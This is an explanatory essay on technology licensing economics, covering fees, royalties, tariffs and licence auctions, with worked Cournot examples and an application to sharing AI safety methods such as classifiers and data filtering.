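# Licensing fees for shared safety technologies and the incentive to adopt them

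## What is being licensed, and how can its owner charge for it?

A technology licence is permission to use a technology that somebody else controls. The owner usually charges for it, through a single payment, a fee for each use, or an auction of a limited number of licences. Since the 1960s economists have studied how this choice affects the inventor's income, the number of firms that adopt an invention, and what happens to the firms that don't. Most of their work concerns inventions that make production cheaper, but owners of technologies that make a product safer face the same choice. Developers of artificial intelligence, for example, have devised methods for making their systems safer, and must decide whether to share those methods with competitors and at what price.

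### What an owner can license

*Successful Technology Licensing* (2015), a manual for negotiators from the United Nations' World Intellectual Property Organization, defines a licence as the owner's consent to the use of intellectual property in exchange for money or something else of value. This consent has value only because the owner has a legal right to refuse it, so there is nothing to license if anyone may use the technology without permission.

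That right can come from a patent, which covers an invention such as a new chemical process, or from copyright, which covers written works, including software and technical manuals. A firm can also license know-how, the practical knowledge it has gained from experience and testing. Know-how has no certificate to prove that it exists, so the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/877* (2026), which sets out how EU competition law treats licensing agreements, gives it a three-part test. The information must be secret, useful for making the product in question, and described fully enough for others to check that it is secret and useful.

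AI models fit badly into this scheme. Training a model produces a set of weights, the numbers (often many billions) that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Henderson and Lemley, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), argue that copyright probably does not protect weights. Copyright requires a human author, and even if a court found one, the weights are probably the kind of functional object that copyright excludes. No court has settled the question, but it matters in practice because open-source licences are essentially copyright licences, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out. A developer that publishes weights under such a licence may therefore have trouble enforcing its conditions. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access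 to the model does not depend on copyright in the same way.

A licence also does not guarantee that a firm will use the technology. WIPO warns negotiators that a signed licence does not by itself transfer a technology, because the licensee (the firm that has bought the right) still has to receive the knowledge and learn to apply it. A safety technology protects people only if firms use it, so uptake here means use in products that customers have, not just access to the technology.

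### Rewarding an invention or spreading it

Knowledge is expensive to produce and cheap to pass on. Much of the later literature on this problem starts from the economist Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Arrow reasoned that if it costs nothing to give a piece of information to one more firm, the best use of that information is to give it to everyone for free. Any price above zero may turn away a firm that would have gained from it, and turning that firm away saves nobody anything. But a price of zero "provides no incentive for investment in research".

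Sometimes no single price can both cover the cost of developing a method and reach every firm that would benefit from it. Suppose a method costs $12 million to develop and nothing to copy, and is worth $2 million to each of ten firms and $0.5 million to each of ten others. At a price of $2 million, the inventor sells ten licences and makes a profit of $8 million, but the other ten firms go without and $5 million of possible benefit is lost. At $0.5 million, all twenty firms buy, but the inventor collects only $10 million and loses $2 million. At zero, all twenty firms use the method and the inventor loses the full $12 million.

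Arrow found two more difficulties. The first is that buyers cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it without paying. A patent helps, because the owner can show the invention and still forbid its use, but buyers often have to go by what similar information was worth to them in the past. The second is that information leaks. Using an idea in a product tends to reveal it, and staff who change employers take what they know with them. Without legal protection, the first buyer can pass the idea on for almost nothing and destroy the inventor's market.

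Leakage helps spread existing knowledge, as Arrow noted, and hurts only the incentive to produce more. He concluded that governments, or other bodies not guided by profit and loss, would have to pay for part of research, so that the inventor's reward would not have to come from charging users.

### Four ways to charge

A fixed fee is a single payment that does not depend on how much the licensee uses the technology. A per-use royalty is a payment for each unit sold or each use made. A two-part tariff combines them, like a taxi fare with a flat charge plus a rate per mile. In a licence auction, the owner announces a set number of licences and sells them to the highest bidders.

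Real contracts do not always fit these categories neatly. A fixed fee may be paid in instalments. A royalty may be a percentage of the licensee's revenue rather than a sum per unit, and WIPO reports that many such royalties, perhaps most, lie between 0.5% and 5%. Licensees like to negotiate a maximum total payment, and owners a minimum. Both terms make a royalty more like a fixed fee. A licensee that has reached the maximum pays nothing for further units, and one whose royalties would fall below the minimum pays the minimum however little it sells.

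All the basic forms are common. The largest survey cited in *Optimal patent licensing* (Ma, Sen and Tauman, 2024) is Vishwasrao's study of 4,025 licences that foreign firms granted to manufacturers in India. Of these, 36% used a fee alone, 12% a per-unit royalty alone and 28% both. In the remaining 24%, the foreign firm also took a share in the licensee's business. The popularity of royalties is somewhat at odds with theory, since *Fees versus royalties and the private value of a patent* (Kamien and Tauman, 1986) shows that, in its model, a fixed fee is better for both the inventor and consumers.

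### What a licence is worth to a firm

What a firm will pay for a license depends on how it competes. The licensing literature mostly uses a model that goes back to the nineteenth-century French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. In this model, several firms sell the same product. Each decides how much to produce, and the price settles at the level where buyers take the total output. The market is in equilibrium when no firm could earn more by changing its output if the others kept theirs the same.

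Take the simplest case, in which the price equals *a* − *Q*, where *Q* is the total output of all firms and *a* is the price at which nobody buys. There are *n* firms, and firm *i* has a constant cost of *cᵢ* per unit. Its output is then

*qᵢ* = (*a* − *n* × *cᵢ* + the sum of its rivals' unit costs) / (*n* + 1),

as long as this comes out positive. A firm produces more when its own costs are low, and also when its rivals' costs are high. With this kind of demand the margin that a firm earns on each unit happens to equal the number of units it sells, so its profit is simply *qᵢ* squared.

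Now let two firms compete with *a* = 100 and a unit cost of 55 each. By the formula each makes (100 − 110 + 55) / 3 = 15 units and a profit of 225. An inventor offers a process that cuts the unit cost to 40. These are the outcomes before anyone has paid for a licence:

| Who has the process | Price | Profit of a firm with it | Profit of a firm without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither firm | 70 | – | 225 |
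| One firm | 65 | 625 | 100 |
| Both firms | 60 | 400 | 100 if it alone gave the process up |

A firm will pay up to the difference between its profit with a licence and its profit without one, given what its rivals do. That difference is 625 − 225 = 400 if the rival has no licence and 400 − 100 = 300 if the rival has one.

When both firms have the process, each earns 400, only 175 more than the 225 it earned before the invention. Yet each would pay up to 300 for the licence, because a firm that refuses it while its rival accepts falls from 225 to 100. Part of the fee is for avoiding that loss. If the owner charged the full 300, each firm would be left with 100, making it worse off than if the process had never been invented.

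The two main forms of payment are a fixed fee and a per-unit royalty. A firm pays a fixed fee before it decides how much to produce, so the fee does not affect that decision, and the licensee competes with its full cost advantage. A royalty adds to the cost of every unit, so the licensee produces less than it would under a fixed fee. A royalty of 5, for example, raises its unit cost from 40 to 45. No firm would accept a royalty above 15, since it could keep using the old process at a unit cost of 55.

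A large enough improvement lets its sole holder charge the full monopoly price and still drive everyone else out. Economists call such an invention a drastic innovation. If the new process cut the unit cost to 10, for example, a firm with the market to itself would charge 55, halfway between 10 and 100. That price equals the unit cost of a rival using the old process, so the rival could no longer make a profit.

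The inventor in this example sells nothing in the market where the two firms compete, which makes it an outside owner. A competing owner earns money from each licence but loses sales to the firms its licences make stronger.

### Safety methods and what they cost

A safety method is a technique, tool or model that makes an AI system less likely to cause harm. These methods vary widely in how much they cost and when those costs arise.

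*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a screening system for the company's Claude models. Classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, monitor the conversation and block attempts to get help with things like chemical or biological weapons. The first version cut the success rate of such attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but it required 23.7% more computing and raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points. The newer version screens all traffic with a check that uses very little computing and reuses calculations the model has already made, then sends only suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. This reduced the extra computing to about 1% and refusals of harmless requests to 0.05%.

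Some methods are free to obtain but cost money to use. Anyone can download the model described in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) at no charge. The model judges whether a message breaks a safety policy that the developer has written. It reasons through each case, which takes time and computing, and OpenAI says this makes it hard to apply to everything on a large platform. OpenAI has devoted as much as 16% of total computing to this kind of safety reasoning for some of its own launches.

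*Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from a model's training data, so that the model never learned the material. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used in training, and the paper reported no loss in unrelated abilities. A developer pays for the filtering once, and it doesn't make the finished model more expensive to run.

The running cost of a safety method is the computing, delay or lost performance that each use involves, excluding any licence fee. Anthropic's screening has a running cost and the data filter has practically none. The safety tax, or alignment tax, is broader. It covers every disadvantage a developer accepts to make its system safer, including one-off expenses such as filtering and the months that researchers spend on the work. An entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, describes two extremes.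 With no tax, nobody has a reason to release the unsafe version, while a maximal tax makes the safe system useless and leaves a choice between an unsafe system and none. Real cases lie between these extremes. The entry credits the researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two responses, which are for developers to become willing to accept the tax or for researchers to reduce it.

### A licence that a firm may not want for free

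The adopter bears these costs, but most of the benefit goes to other people. A screening system that keeps someone from building a biological weapon protects the customers of rival firms, and people who have never used an AI model, as much as it protects the customers of the firm that paid for the computing. The shared benefit of a safety method is the part of its value that goes to rivals and the public rather than to the adopter.

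Ordinary licensing theory fits safety methods poorly because it deals with technologies that help the buyer beat its rivals, and a safety method may put the buyer at a disadvantage. For example, the two firms with unit costs of 55 could be offered a method that makes their product safer but adds a running cost of 3 per unit. If customers will not pay extra for the safety and only one firm adopts the method, that firm's profit falls from 225 to 169, and its rival's rises from 225 to 256. The firm's willingness to pay for the method is therefore −56. If the rival has already adopted it, the firm's willingness to pay is −60, because adopting would mean giving up its current cost advantage.

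How often this happens depends on the size of the running cost, which may be more manageable than it seems. If fewer than 1% of tasks carry a catastrophic risk, a developer could keep the expensive treatment for those and spread its cost over all the rest. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this possibility in response to the standard objection that a laboratory paying a large safety tax will lose out to one that does not. The objection assumes that the tax falls on everything a system does. Anthropic's two-stage screening already works along similar lines to the proposal. The approach relies on a cheap and dependable way to identify the dangerous tasks, and a method that missed them would save money but weaken the protection.

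However, even a small running cost still makes adoption a net loss if the adopter gets nothing back for it. In the example, neither firm would adopt the method on its own even if the licence were free. The owner, a customer, an insurer or the state would first have to cover the shortfall of 56.

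## Who adopts under a fixed fee, and who under a per-use royalty?

How an owner charges for a technology can determine whether every firm in an industry adopts it or only a few. Economists usually study this choice with a game that Kamien and Tauman analysed in *Fees versus royalties and the private value of a patent*. An outside owner has a patented process that it can license to *n* firms making the same product. The owner first sets its terms, such as a fee of $1 million or a royalty of $2 per unit. Each firm then decides whether to buy a licence. Once the firms know which of them have the process, they all choose how much to produce, and their total output determines the price, as in the Cournot model.

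To find the outcome, one works backwards from the last stage, which gives each firm's profit for every possible number of licensees. Those profits determine how many firms will buy on any given terms. The owner foresees this and picks the terms that bring in the most money. The result is a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that at every stage each player does the best it can, given what the others do and what will follow.

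### Three firms and a fixed fee

Suppose three firms sell in a market where the price equals 24 minus total output, and each has a unit cost of 12. By the formula in the previous section, each makes 3 units and earns a profit of 9. An outside owner then offers a process that cuts the unit cost to 8.

If one firm takes the process, it earns 36 before paying for the licence, and its two rivals earn 4 each. If two firms take it, they earn 25 each and the third earns 1. If all three take it, each earns 16. The table works out each firm's willingness to pay and the owner's income:

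| Number of licensees | Licensee's profit before the fee | Its profit if it backed out | Highest fee it would pay | Owner's income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 36 | 9 | 27 | 27 |
| 2 | 25 | 4 | 21 | 42 |
| 3 | 16 | 1 | 15 | 45 |

Only one firm buys the licence at a fee of 27, two buy at 21, and all three buy at 15. If the licence is open to any firm that pays (auctions work differently), the owner earns the most at the lowest of these fees, collecting 45 from three firms compared with 42 from two or 27 from one.

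Each firm is left with 16 − 15 = 1, down from 9 before the process existed. All three would be better off if they all refused, but no firm gains by refusing alone. If neither rival has a licence, buying one for 15 raises a firm's profit from 9 to 21. If one rival has a licence, buying raises it from 4 to 10. If both do, the firm ends up with 1 either way, and would buy if the fee were slightly lower. As in the earlier example with two firms, all three adopt the technology because being left out is the worse alternative, even though they end up poorer.

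The process raises the three firms' combined profit before fees from 27 to 48, a gain of 21. The owner collects 45 in fees, so the remaining 24 comes out of profits the firms were already making, 8 from each.

### The same process under a royalty

If the owner instead charges a royalty of *r* per unit, a licensee's unit cost becomes 8 + *r*, so the highest royalty firms will accept is 4. At any royalty up to 4, all three firms buy and each makes (16 − *r*) / 4 units. The owner's income is *r* times the total output. This income rises with *r* up to the limit of 4, where total output is 9 and the owner collects 4 × 9 = 36.

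The per-use royalty changes nothing for anyone except the owner. Each firm still has an effective unit cost of 12, makes 3 units and earns 9, and customers still pay 15. Under the fixed fee, total output rises from 9 to 12 and the price falls from 15 to 12.

The royalty earns the owner less than the fixed fee because a firm loses nothing by turning it down. A firm that turns down the fixed fee competes with two rivals whose unit costs are 8 and earns only 1, so it will pay more to adopt. If it turns down the royalty, its rivals' unit costs are still 12 once they have paid the owner, and it earns 9, as before. The owner can therefore charge a royalty only for the money that the process saves.

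The process also produces a smaller total benefit under the royalty. The only benefit is a saving of 4 on each of 9 units, and the owner collects all 36. Under the fixed fee, customers save 3 on each of the 9 units they were already buying and get another 4.5 from buying 3 more, for a gain of 31.5. The owner gains 45 and the firms lose 24, so the total benefit is 52.5.

*Patent licensing in a Cournot oligopoly* (Sen and Tauman, 2018) shows that a royalty can even keep the price above what a monopolist would charge. Suppose the process cut the unit cost to 4. A monopolist using it would charge 14. Three competing licensees that each paid a royalty of 8 per unit would still have an effective unit cost of 12 and would charge 15.

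### The theorem and its assumptions

The example illustrates Kamien and Tauman's theorem that a fixed fee is better than a royalty for both the owner and consumers. They also proved that the owner will license a single firm only if the innovation is drastic. In the example, the process would be drastic only if it cut the unit cost to zero. A sole licensee could then charge its monopoly price of 12, drive out both rivals and earn 144. It would pay up to 135 for the licence, while two licences would bring in 128 and three would bring in 108.

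In *Impact of Licensing Schemes on the Private Value of a Patent*, Ino (2009) explains the ranking generally by the way a royalty partly offsets its own gains. A higher rate brings in more per unit, but licensees then produce less, so the owner collects on fewer units. A fixed fee has no such effect on output.

The theorem assumes that the firms are identical, make the same product and have a unit cost that doesn't change with output. It also assumes that the price falls in a straight line as output rises, and that everybody knows how much the process saves and how large the market is. In the model, the owner sells nothing in that market, and firms must take its offer or leave it. The model leaves out the cost of writing contracts and of counting the units on which a licensee owes royalties.

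Sen and Tauman replaced the assumption of a straight-line demand curve with a much wider range of curves and still found that fixed fees lead to lower prices than royalties. But the owner's preference for a fixed fee can reverse simply because there are more firms.

### Many firms

Suppose twenty firms compete in the same market and the process cuts the unit cost from 12 to 7. With a fixed fee, the owner earns the most, about 54, by selling three licences. The three licensees bring the price down to 11.25. Since this is below the old unit cost, the other seventeen firms stop producing. With a royalty of 5 per unit, all twenty firms take a licence and the owner earns about 57.

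The royalty earns more here because the owner can license only a whole number of firms. The owner would like to license just enough firms to bring the price down to 12, the old unit cost, which would take 2.4 firms in a very large industry. Two licensees are too few, and three compete away some of the profit the owner hoped to collect. A royalty avoids this problem because the owner can set the rate equal to the saving per unit. Sen and Tauman prove that for almost any size of saving, an owner facing enough firms earns more from a royalty than from a fixed fee. The saving of 4 in the three-firm example is an exception because three licensees bring the price to exactly 12, so the fixed fee earns slightly more however many firms there are.

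They also show that a royalty always leads every firm to adopt the invention, while a fixed fee generally does not. But a royalty can still result in less use of the invention. In the example with twenty firms, the three licensees that pay a fixed fee make 12.75 units in total with the new process, while the twenty that pay a royalty make only 11.43. Every unit on the market comes from the new process under either form of payment, so the number of licensees is a misleading measure of uptake in this case.

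The old process can also survive under a fixed fee. If the unit cost fell a little further, to 6.5, the owner would sell only two licences. The price would stay just above 12, and the other eighteen firms would keep using the old process, though together they would make only about 7% of total output.

The assumption of constant unit cost also favours fixed fees. In practice, a firm that expands quickly may run short of machines or skilled staff, which makes additional units more expensive. Ino (2010), in *Fee Versus Royalties in General Cost functions*, shows that when costs rise this way, a royalty earns the owner more than a fixed fee once there are enough firms. An owner that charges a fixed fee restricts the number of licensees, and each then produces so much that its unit costs rise. A royalty spreads production over many firms, so each can stay small.

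### Combining a fee with a royalty

An owner does not have to choose between the two. In the three-firm example, it could offer every firm a two-part tariff with a royalty of 1 per unit and a fixed fee of about 11.8. All three would accept, and the owner would earn more than with either form alone:

| Terms | Total output | Price | Each firm keeps | Owner's income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
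| No new process | 9 | 15 | 9 | – |
| Royalty of 4 | 9 | 15 | 9 | 36 |
| Fixed fee of 15 | 12 | 12 | 1 | 45 |
| Royalty of 1 and fixed fee of 11.8 | 11.25 | 12.75 | 2.25 | 46.7 |

The small royalty makes the licensees compete a little less hard. Total profit before payments to the owner rises from 48 to 53.4, and the owner collects most of it through the fixed fee. If the royalty were much higher, a firm without a licence would face weaker competition from its rivals, so the owner would have to cut the fixed fee by more than the royalty brought in.

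Ma and colleagues worked out when each combination of fees is best for an outside owner, with a percentage of the licensee's revenue as a third element. They found that an owner never needs all three. With four or more firms and linear demand, a fixed fee alone is best for inventions that save little. For larger savings, a fixed fee with a per-unit royalty is always among the best choices. If there is only one possible buyer, a fixed fee alone is best, because there is no competition between licensees that a royalty could soften.

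Two-part tariffs also spread an invention widely. Sen and Tauman (2007), in *General licensing schemes for a cost-reducing innovation*, found that an owner who can combine a fixed fee with a royalty licenses practically every firm, as long as the innovation is not drastic. Consumers gain and the firms lose, as in the last row of the table.

### What owners charge in practice

Rostoker's survey of 37 American corporations in the early 1980s is the classic evidence on real contracts. Hernández-Murillo and Llobet (2004) report in *Patent Licensing Revisited* that 46% of the licences combined a royalty with a fee, 36% used a royalty alone and 13% used a fee alone, though Sen and Tauman put the share for royalties alone at 39%. Contracts also varied by industry. According to Ma and colleagues, 55% of licences in the electrical industry used a royalty alone, while 58% of those in the transportation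 industry combined a royalty with a down payment.

The pattern has changed less than one might expect. In *Evidence-Based Patent Damages*, Guan examined 400 patent licences of publicly traded companies, most of them apparently signed after 2000. Of these, 43% had both a royalty and an upfront fee, 24% had only a royalty and 13.5% had only a lump sum. Another 17% were royalty-free, and the rest had their terms blacked out. The sample consists of contracts that were important to the companies' business, so it may not be representative of small licences between private firms.

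Some owners that granted royalty-free licenses received shares in the licensee or permission to use its patents in return. One owner gave its supplier a free license so that the supplier could make the patented product for it.

An older collection of more than 4,000 technology licences supports the same conclusion. Economists Incorporated's *Empirical Data on "Comparable Licenses" in Patent Infringement Suits* reports that only a third of the patent licences in the collection relied on a running royalty alone. The others combined a royalty with a fixed fee, charged only a fixed fee, or were free.

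Most real royalties are a percentage of sales, while the theory usually assumes a fixed amount per unit. In Guan's sample, 247 contracts used a percentage and only 21 a fixed amount. Ma and colleagues show that an outside owner can generally bring about the same prices and quantities with either kind, so the difference matters less than it seems. A cap can also turn a percentage royalty into a fixed amount per unit. According to *Why a Non-Discriminatory Royalty Surcharge Is Not Chip-Neutral* (2026), the chip company Qualcomm typically charged phone makers 5% of a handset's price for its patents, up to a maximum of $20, so the royalty was the same for every handset that sold for more than $400. Apple paid a flat $7.50 per handset, and many of Qualcomm's contracts also included an upfront fee.

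### Why royalties are so common

The results for large industries partly explain why these contracts differ from what the 1986 theorem predicts. Owners that compete with their licensees have separate reasons to prefer royalties. The other explanations involve what the two sides don't know about the technology and what the owner still has to do after signing.

Nobody can be sure in advance how well a new technology will sell. A licensee that pays a fixed fee loses that money if the product fails, while one that pays a royalty owes little or nothing. Ino shows that a royalty has the advantage only if the licensee is less willing than the owner to take this risk. If both care only about the average result, the fixed fee still earns more on average.

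The evidence that risk drives the choice is mixed. Some of it comes from farming, where a landowner can charge a fixed rent or take a share of the crop, much like a royalty. *Running royalty and patent citations* (Wada, 2004) describes a study of Indian farms in which the crops with the most variable harvests tended to grow on land rented for cash. If landowners and tenants shared crops mainly to share risk, we would expect those crops to tend to grow on sharecropped land instead.

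Private information is another explanation. An owner usually knows more than a buyer about how good its technology is, and an owner with a useless invention would rather have cash now than a share of future sales. Accepting a royalty therefore gives the buyer a reason to believe the technology is good. The logic is sound, but Wada notes that empirical research has not clearly confirmed it.

A third explanation, which has better evidence, is that the owner often has to keep helping the licensee. Jensen and Thursby, in *Proofs and Prototypes for Sale*, surveyed American universities and found that most of the inventions the universities licensed were at an early stage and needed the inventor's cooperation to become products. An owner that has already received a fixed fee has little reason to keep helping, whereas one that receives a royalty earns more if the licensee succeeds.

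Data from Spain fit this explanation. Law (1998), in *Inter-Temporal Tie-Ins*, reports that among licences covering both a patent and know-how, 81% relied mainly on payments that varied with output or sales. Among licences for a patent alone, 53% relied mainly on fixed fees. The comparison cannot prove that the need for help caused the difference, since inventions that come with know-how may differ in other ways, and only a small part of the sample involved patents. But the gap is large, and neither industry size nor the number of licences would obviously explain it.

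Royalties require someone to measure how much the technology is used, a practical drawback that the basic model ignores. The licensee has a reason to report too few sales, and the two sides may disagree about which products use the technology. Wada looked for signs of this in patent licences between American and Japanese firms, using the number of later patents that cite the licensed one. A heavily cited patent has probably led to many new products, and each can cause a dispute over whether the licensee owes a royalty. Running royalties were less common for these patents. This also counts against the idea that royalties are mainly a way to share risk, because Wada treats heavily cited patents as riskier. However, citations are an indirect measure and may reflect a patent's value as much as the difficulty of tracking its use.

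### Large and small users

In the basic model, all firms are the same size and would save the same amount per unit. Real firms differ, so a single fixed fee can keep the smaller ones from adopting.

In another example, four firms do not compete with each other. If use were free, one large firm would use a method 100,000 times a year and gain $500,000 from it, while three small firms would each use it 20,000 times and gain $100,000. For all four, use falls steadily as the price per use rises, reaching zero at $10.

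If the owner can set only one fixed fee, it will charge $500,000 and sell to the large firm alone. To sell to the small firms as well, it would have to lower the fee to $100,000 for everyone, which would bring in only $400,000 from the four firms. The owner also can't base its fees on what each firm says its size is, because the large firm would have an incentive to understate it.

A choice of contracts solves part of this problem. Suppose the owner lets each firm choose between unlimited use for $436,000 and a two-part tariff of $16,000 plus $6 per use. On the two-part tariff, a small firm uses the method 8,000 times and pays $64,000 in total, which is what those uses are worth to it. The large firm could also choose this tariff and would gain $64,000 by doing so. The owner therefore has to reduce the price of unlimited use from $500,000 to $436,000, which leaves the large firm equally well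 off under either contract. The owner earns $628,000 instead of $500,000, and all four firms have a licence.

The $6 royalty still cuts the small firms' use of the method from 20,000 to 8,000 times a year, even though the extra uses would cost the owner nothing. A lower royalty would increase their use, but it would also make the two-part tariff more attractive to the large firm, so the owner would have to cut the price of unlimited use further.

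Hernández-Murillo and Llobet analysed the same problem for firms that do compete. In their model, many small firms sell similar but not identical products, and each firm knows how much the invention would save it, but the owner does not. The owner's best strategy is to offer a range of two-part tariffs, each combining a fixed fee with a royalty. Firms that save the most choose a high fixed fee and a low royalty, and firms that save less choose the reverse. In their simulations, where the saving ranged from zero to 80% of the unit cost, these tariffs always attracted more licensees than a single fixed fee.

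Some real contracts have a similar effect. Economists Incorporated found that many licences charge a lower rate as sales grow, for example 2% on the first $10 million and 1% after that. Falling rates were by far the most common sliding scale for high-tech products and medical devices, but pharmaceutical rates generally rose with sales.

In the four-firm example, the extra licensees are a clear gain to society, since each small firm gets some use out of a method it would otherwise not have. The gain is less clear when licensees compete, because the owner also uses the royalty to keep their prices high, so that they earn more and can pay more for a licence. This effect grows stronger as the products become more alike. In the simulations, as products became more alike, the share of firms with a licence rose to 100% under two-part tariffs but fell towards zero under a single fixed fee.

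Hernández-Murillo and Llobet found that consumers were always worse off under the two-part tariffs than under the single fee, and that they lost more than the owner and the firms gained. More firms had the technology under the tariffs, but the royalty kept too much of the technology's benefit from reaching consumers. Even so, consumers and firms did better under the tariffs than if everyone had kept the old technology.

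## What changes when licences are auctioned?

An owner that offers a licence to every firm at a fixed fee lets the firms decide how many of them will have the technology. In a licence auction, the owner sets the number in advance, which makes it more costly for a firm to decline. When a firm drops out of an auction, another bidder takes the licence, so the firm competes with one more licensee than if it had declined a fixed fee and left the licence unsold.

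### Two licences for three firms

In the earlier example of three firms, the new process cuts a firm's unit cost from 12 to 8. If the owner auctions a single licence, the winner earns 36 and each loser earns 4, so a firm will bid up to 32. It would pay a fixed fee of only 27 for the same licence, because it would keep its old profit of 9 if it declined.

| Licences auctioned | Winner's profit before paying | Loser's profit | Winning bid | Owner's income | Income from a fixed fee |
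| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 36 | 4 | 32 | 32 | 27 |
| 2 | 25 | 1 | 24 | 48 | 42 |
| 3 | 16 | – | 15 | 45 | 45 |

With three licences for three firms, no firm has to outbid another, and bids could fall to zero. The owner therefore has to set a minimum bid of 15, which makes the auction equivalent to a fixed fee.

The owner earns the most by auctioning two licences at 24 each, for a total of 48. Each winner keeps 25 − 24 = 1 and the loser also earns 1, so every firm's profit falls from 9 to 1. The loser keeps using the old process and makes 1 of the 11 units on the market. Customers pay 13 per unit, compared with 12 when all three firms buy licences at a fixed fee. Compared with the fixed fee, the auction earns the owner 3 more but leaves customers and the firms worse off by a combined 11.5, so the total gain from the process falls from 52.5 to 44.

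The owner doesn't need to hold an auction. As Sen and Tauman note, it can announce a price and a limit on the number of licences, and choose at random among the firms that want one. Two licences at 24 each would bring in the same 48, because a rival would take the place of any firm that declined. Picking two firms and making each a private offer at that price wouldn't work. Giebe and Wolfstetter (2007), in *License Auctions with Royalty Contracts for (Winners and) Losers*, explain that a chosen firm would refuse, since its refusal would leave one fewer low-cost firm in the market. The owner could prevent this only by credibly threatening to withdraw the technology from everyone.

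### Bigger improvements, fewer licences

*How to License Intangible Property* (Katz and Shapiro, 1986) analyses a research laboratory that sells licences to competing firms. What one firm will pay depends on how many others buy, so setting a price and selling to every firm that accepts it does not always earn the most. The laboratory should hold an auction if it wants to license only some of the firms, and set a price if it wants to license all of them.

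Their argument applies to more than production processes. According to *Licensing of a lower-cost production process to an asymmetric Cournot duopoly* (Rtischev, 2009), it rests on four assumptions: a single owner can supply further licences at no cost; the buyers are identical and need one licence each; a licensee earns more than a non-licensee; and a non-licensee earns less with every licence a competitor obtains. These conditions could hold for an industry standard or access to a shared facility, but a technology that also protected firms without it might violate the last one.

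Kamien, Oren and Tauman (1992) compared auctions, fixed fees and royalties for a wide range of demand curves in *Optimal licensing of cost-reducing innovation*. They found that an auction was the owner's best strategy unless the improvement was too small, and that royalties were the worst of the three for both the owner and consumers. Firms' profits fell under both auctions and fixed fees. They also showed that the owner never sells more licences than it takes to drive the unlicensed firms out of the market.

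In the three-firm market, the owner sells fewer licences as the improvement grows. If the process saved only 2 per unit, the owner would earn slightly more by licensing all three firms than by auctioning two licences (24.75 against 24). At a saving of 4, it auctions two. At a saving of 10, it would auction just one, for 110, even though the innovation is not drastic, meaning the losers would still make a few units. If the owner instead offered licences to everyone at a fixed fee, it would sell two at that saving. The auction therefore restricts access most for the technologies that would do the most good if every firm had them.

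Katz and Shapiro concluded that an owner's incentive to spread its technology is typically too weak. In the example, a third licence would add 8.5 to the total benefit, but selling it would cost the owner 3.

Creane's *Socially excessive dissemination of patent licenses* shows that an auction can instead sell too many licences when each licensee also has to pay to install the technology. Suppose the process saves only 1 per unit and costs each firm 4.6 to install. The owner would earn the most by auctioning two licences, for 1.4 each. But the total benefit from cheaper production would be about 8.4, less than the 9.2 that the two firms spend on installation. The firms still buy because part of what they gain is business taken from rivals, which is no gain to society. In an auction, they also fear losing business to whoever wins the licence instead. The loss to society is small in this example,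 and it disappears if installation is cheap.

### Buying a licence to keep it from a rival

Rtischev divides a bid into a use value, which is what the firm gains from having the technology, and a loss-prevention value, which is what it would lose if a rival had it. In the auction of a single licence, the bid of 32 consists of 27 in use value and 5 in loss-prevention value.

A firm may bid for a licence only to keep it from a competitor. Suppose two firms sell in a market where the price equals 100 minus total output. One has a unit cost of 20 and the other a unit cost of 48. An inventor auctions an exclusive licence for a process with a unit cost of 45. The process would raise the higher-cost firm's profit from 64 to 100, so that firm will bid up to 36. The lower-cost firm wouldn't use the process, because its unit cost is already lower, but its profit would fall from 1,296 to 1,225 if its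 competitor had the licence. It will therefore bid up to 71, win the licence and leave the process unused.

In Rtischev's model, an inventor can sell a licence for a technology that nobody then uses. This happens with small improvements, and the range of improvements that go unused widens as the gap between the two firms' costs grows. This matters to any owner that cares about uptake, because the highest bidder may be the firm that least wants the technology used.

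### Payments from firms that buy nothing

Kamien and colleagues had already described a way to collect money from firms that do not get a licence. In *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996) developed the idea for buyers that differ in how much harm they would do to one another.

Ukraine inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. By one estimate, keeping the arsenal in working order would have cost over $5 billion a year. Several countries, some of them in the Middle East, were interested in buying fissile material or complete weapons. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared they would spread, so both paid Ukraine to give them up. In 1994 Ukraine received $350 million in American economic aid, another $350 million towards dismantling the weapons and $200 million more from President Clinton. Russia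 was thought to have cancelled about $900 million of Ukrainian debt.

In the model, one owner has a single item to sell. Buyer *i* would gain *vᵢ* from having it, and *i*'s purchase would do harm *hᵢⱼ* to buyer *j*, even if *j* takes no part in the sale. Let *wⱼ* be the largest harm that any rival's purchase could do to buyer *j*.

The owner first asks each buyer whether it will take part. If exactly one refuses, the owner sells the item to whichever rival would hurt that buyer the most. Each buyer therefore compares the terms on offer with its worst fear, and will pay to avoid it. If all of them take part, the owner calculates *vᵢ* minus the total harm to others for every possible buyer. It sells to the buyer with the highest result, or to nobody if all the results are negative. Its income is

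the sum of all *wⱼ* + the larger of zero and the highest value of (*vᵢ* − the sum of *hᵢⱼ* over all other buyers).

Jehiel and colleagues prove that no other way of selling the item earns more when everyone knows these values. They also prove that taking part is each buyer's best choice whatever the others do.

When one licence is sold in the three-firm market, the winner gains 27 and each of the other two firms loses 5. The formula gives 15 + (27 − 10) = 32, the same as an ordinary auction, and the losers pay nothing. But suppose each of three firms would gain 10 from an exclusive licence and lose 8 if a rival had it. An ordinary auction would bring in 10 + 8 = 18. Since a sale would gain the winner 10 but lose the other two firms 16 in total, the owner would earn more by charging all three firms 8 each to keep the technology unlicensed, which would bring in 24.

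The firms would be better off if they all refused to deal with the owner, since they would then lose nothing. But an agreement to refuse would not hold unless they could pay each other to keep it. If the other two refused, any one firm could buy the licence for just under 10 and make a small gain.

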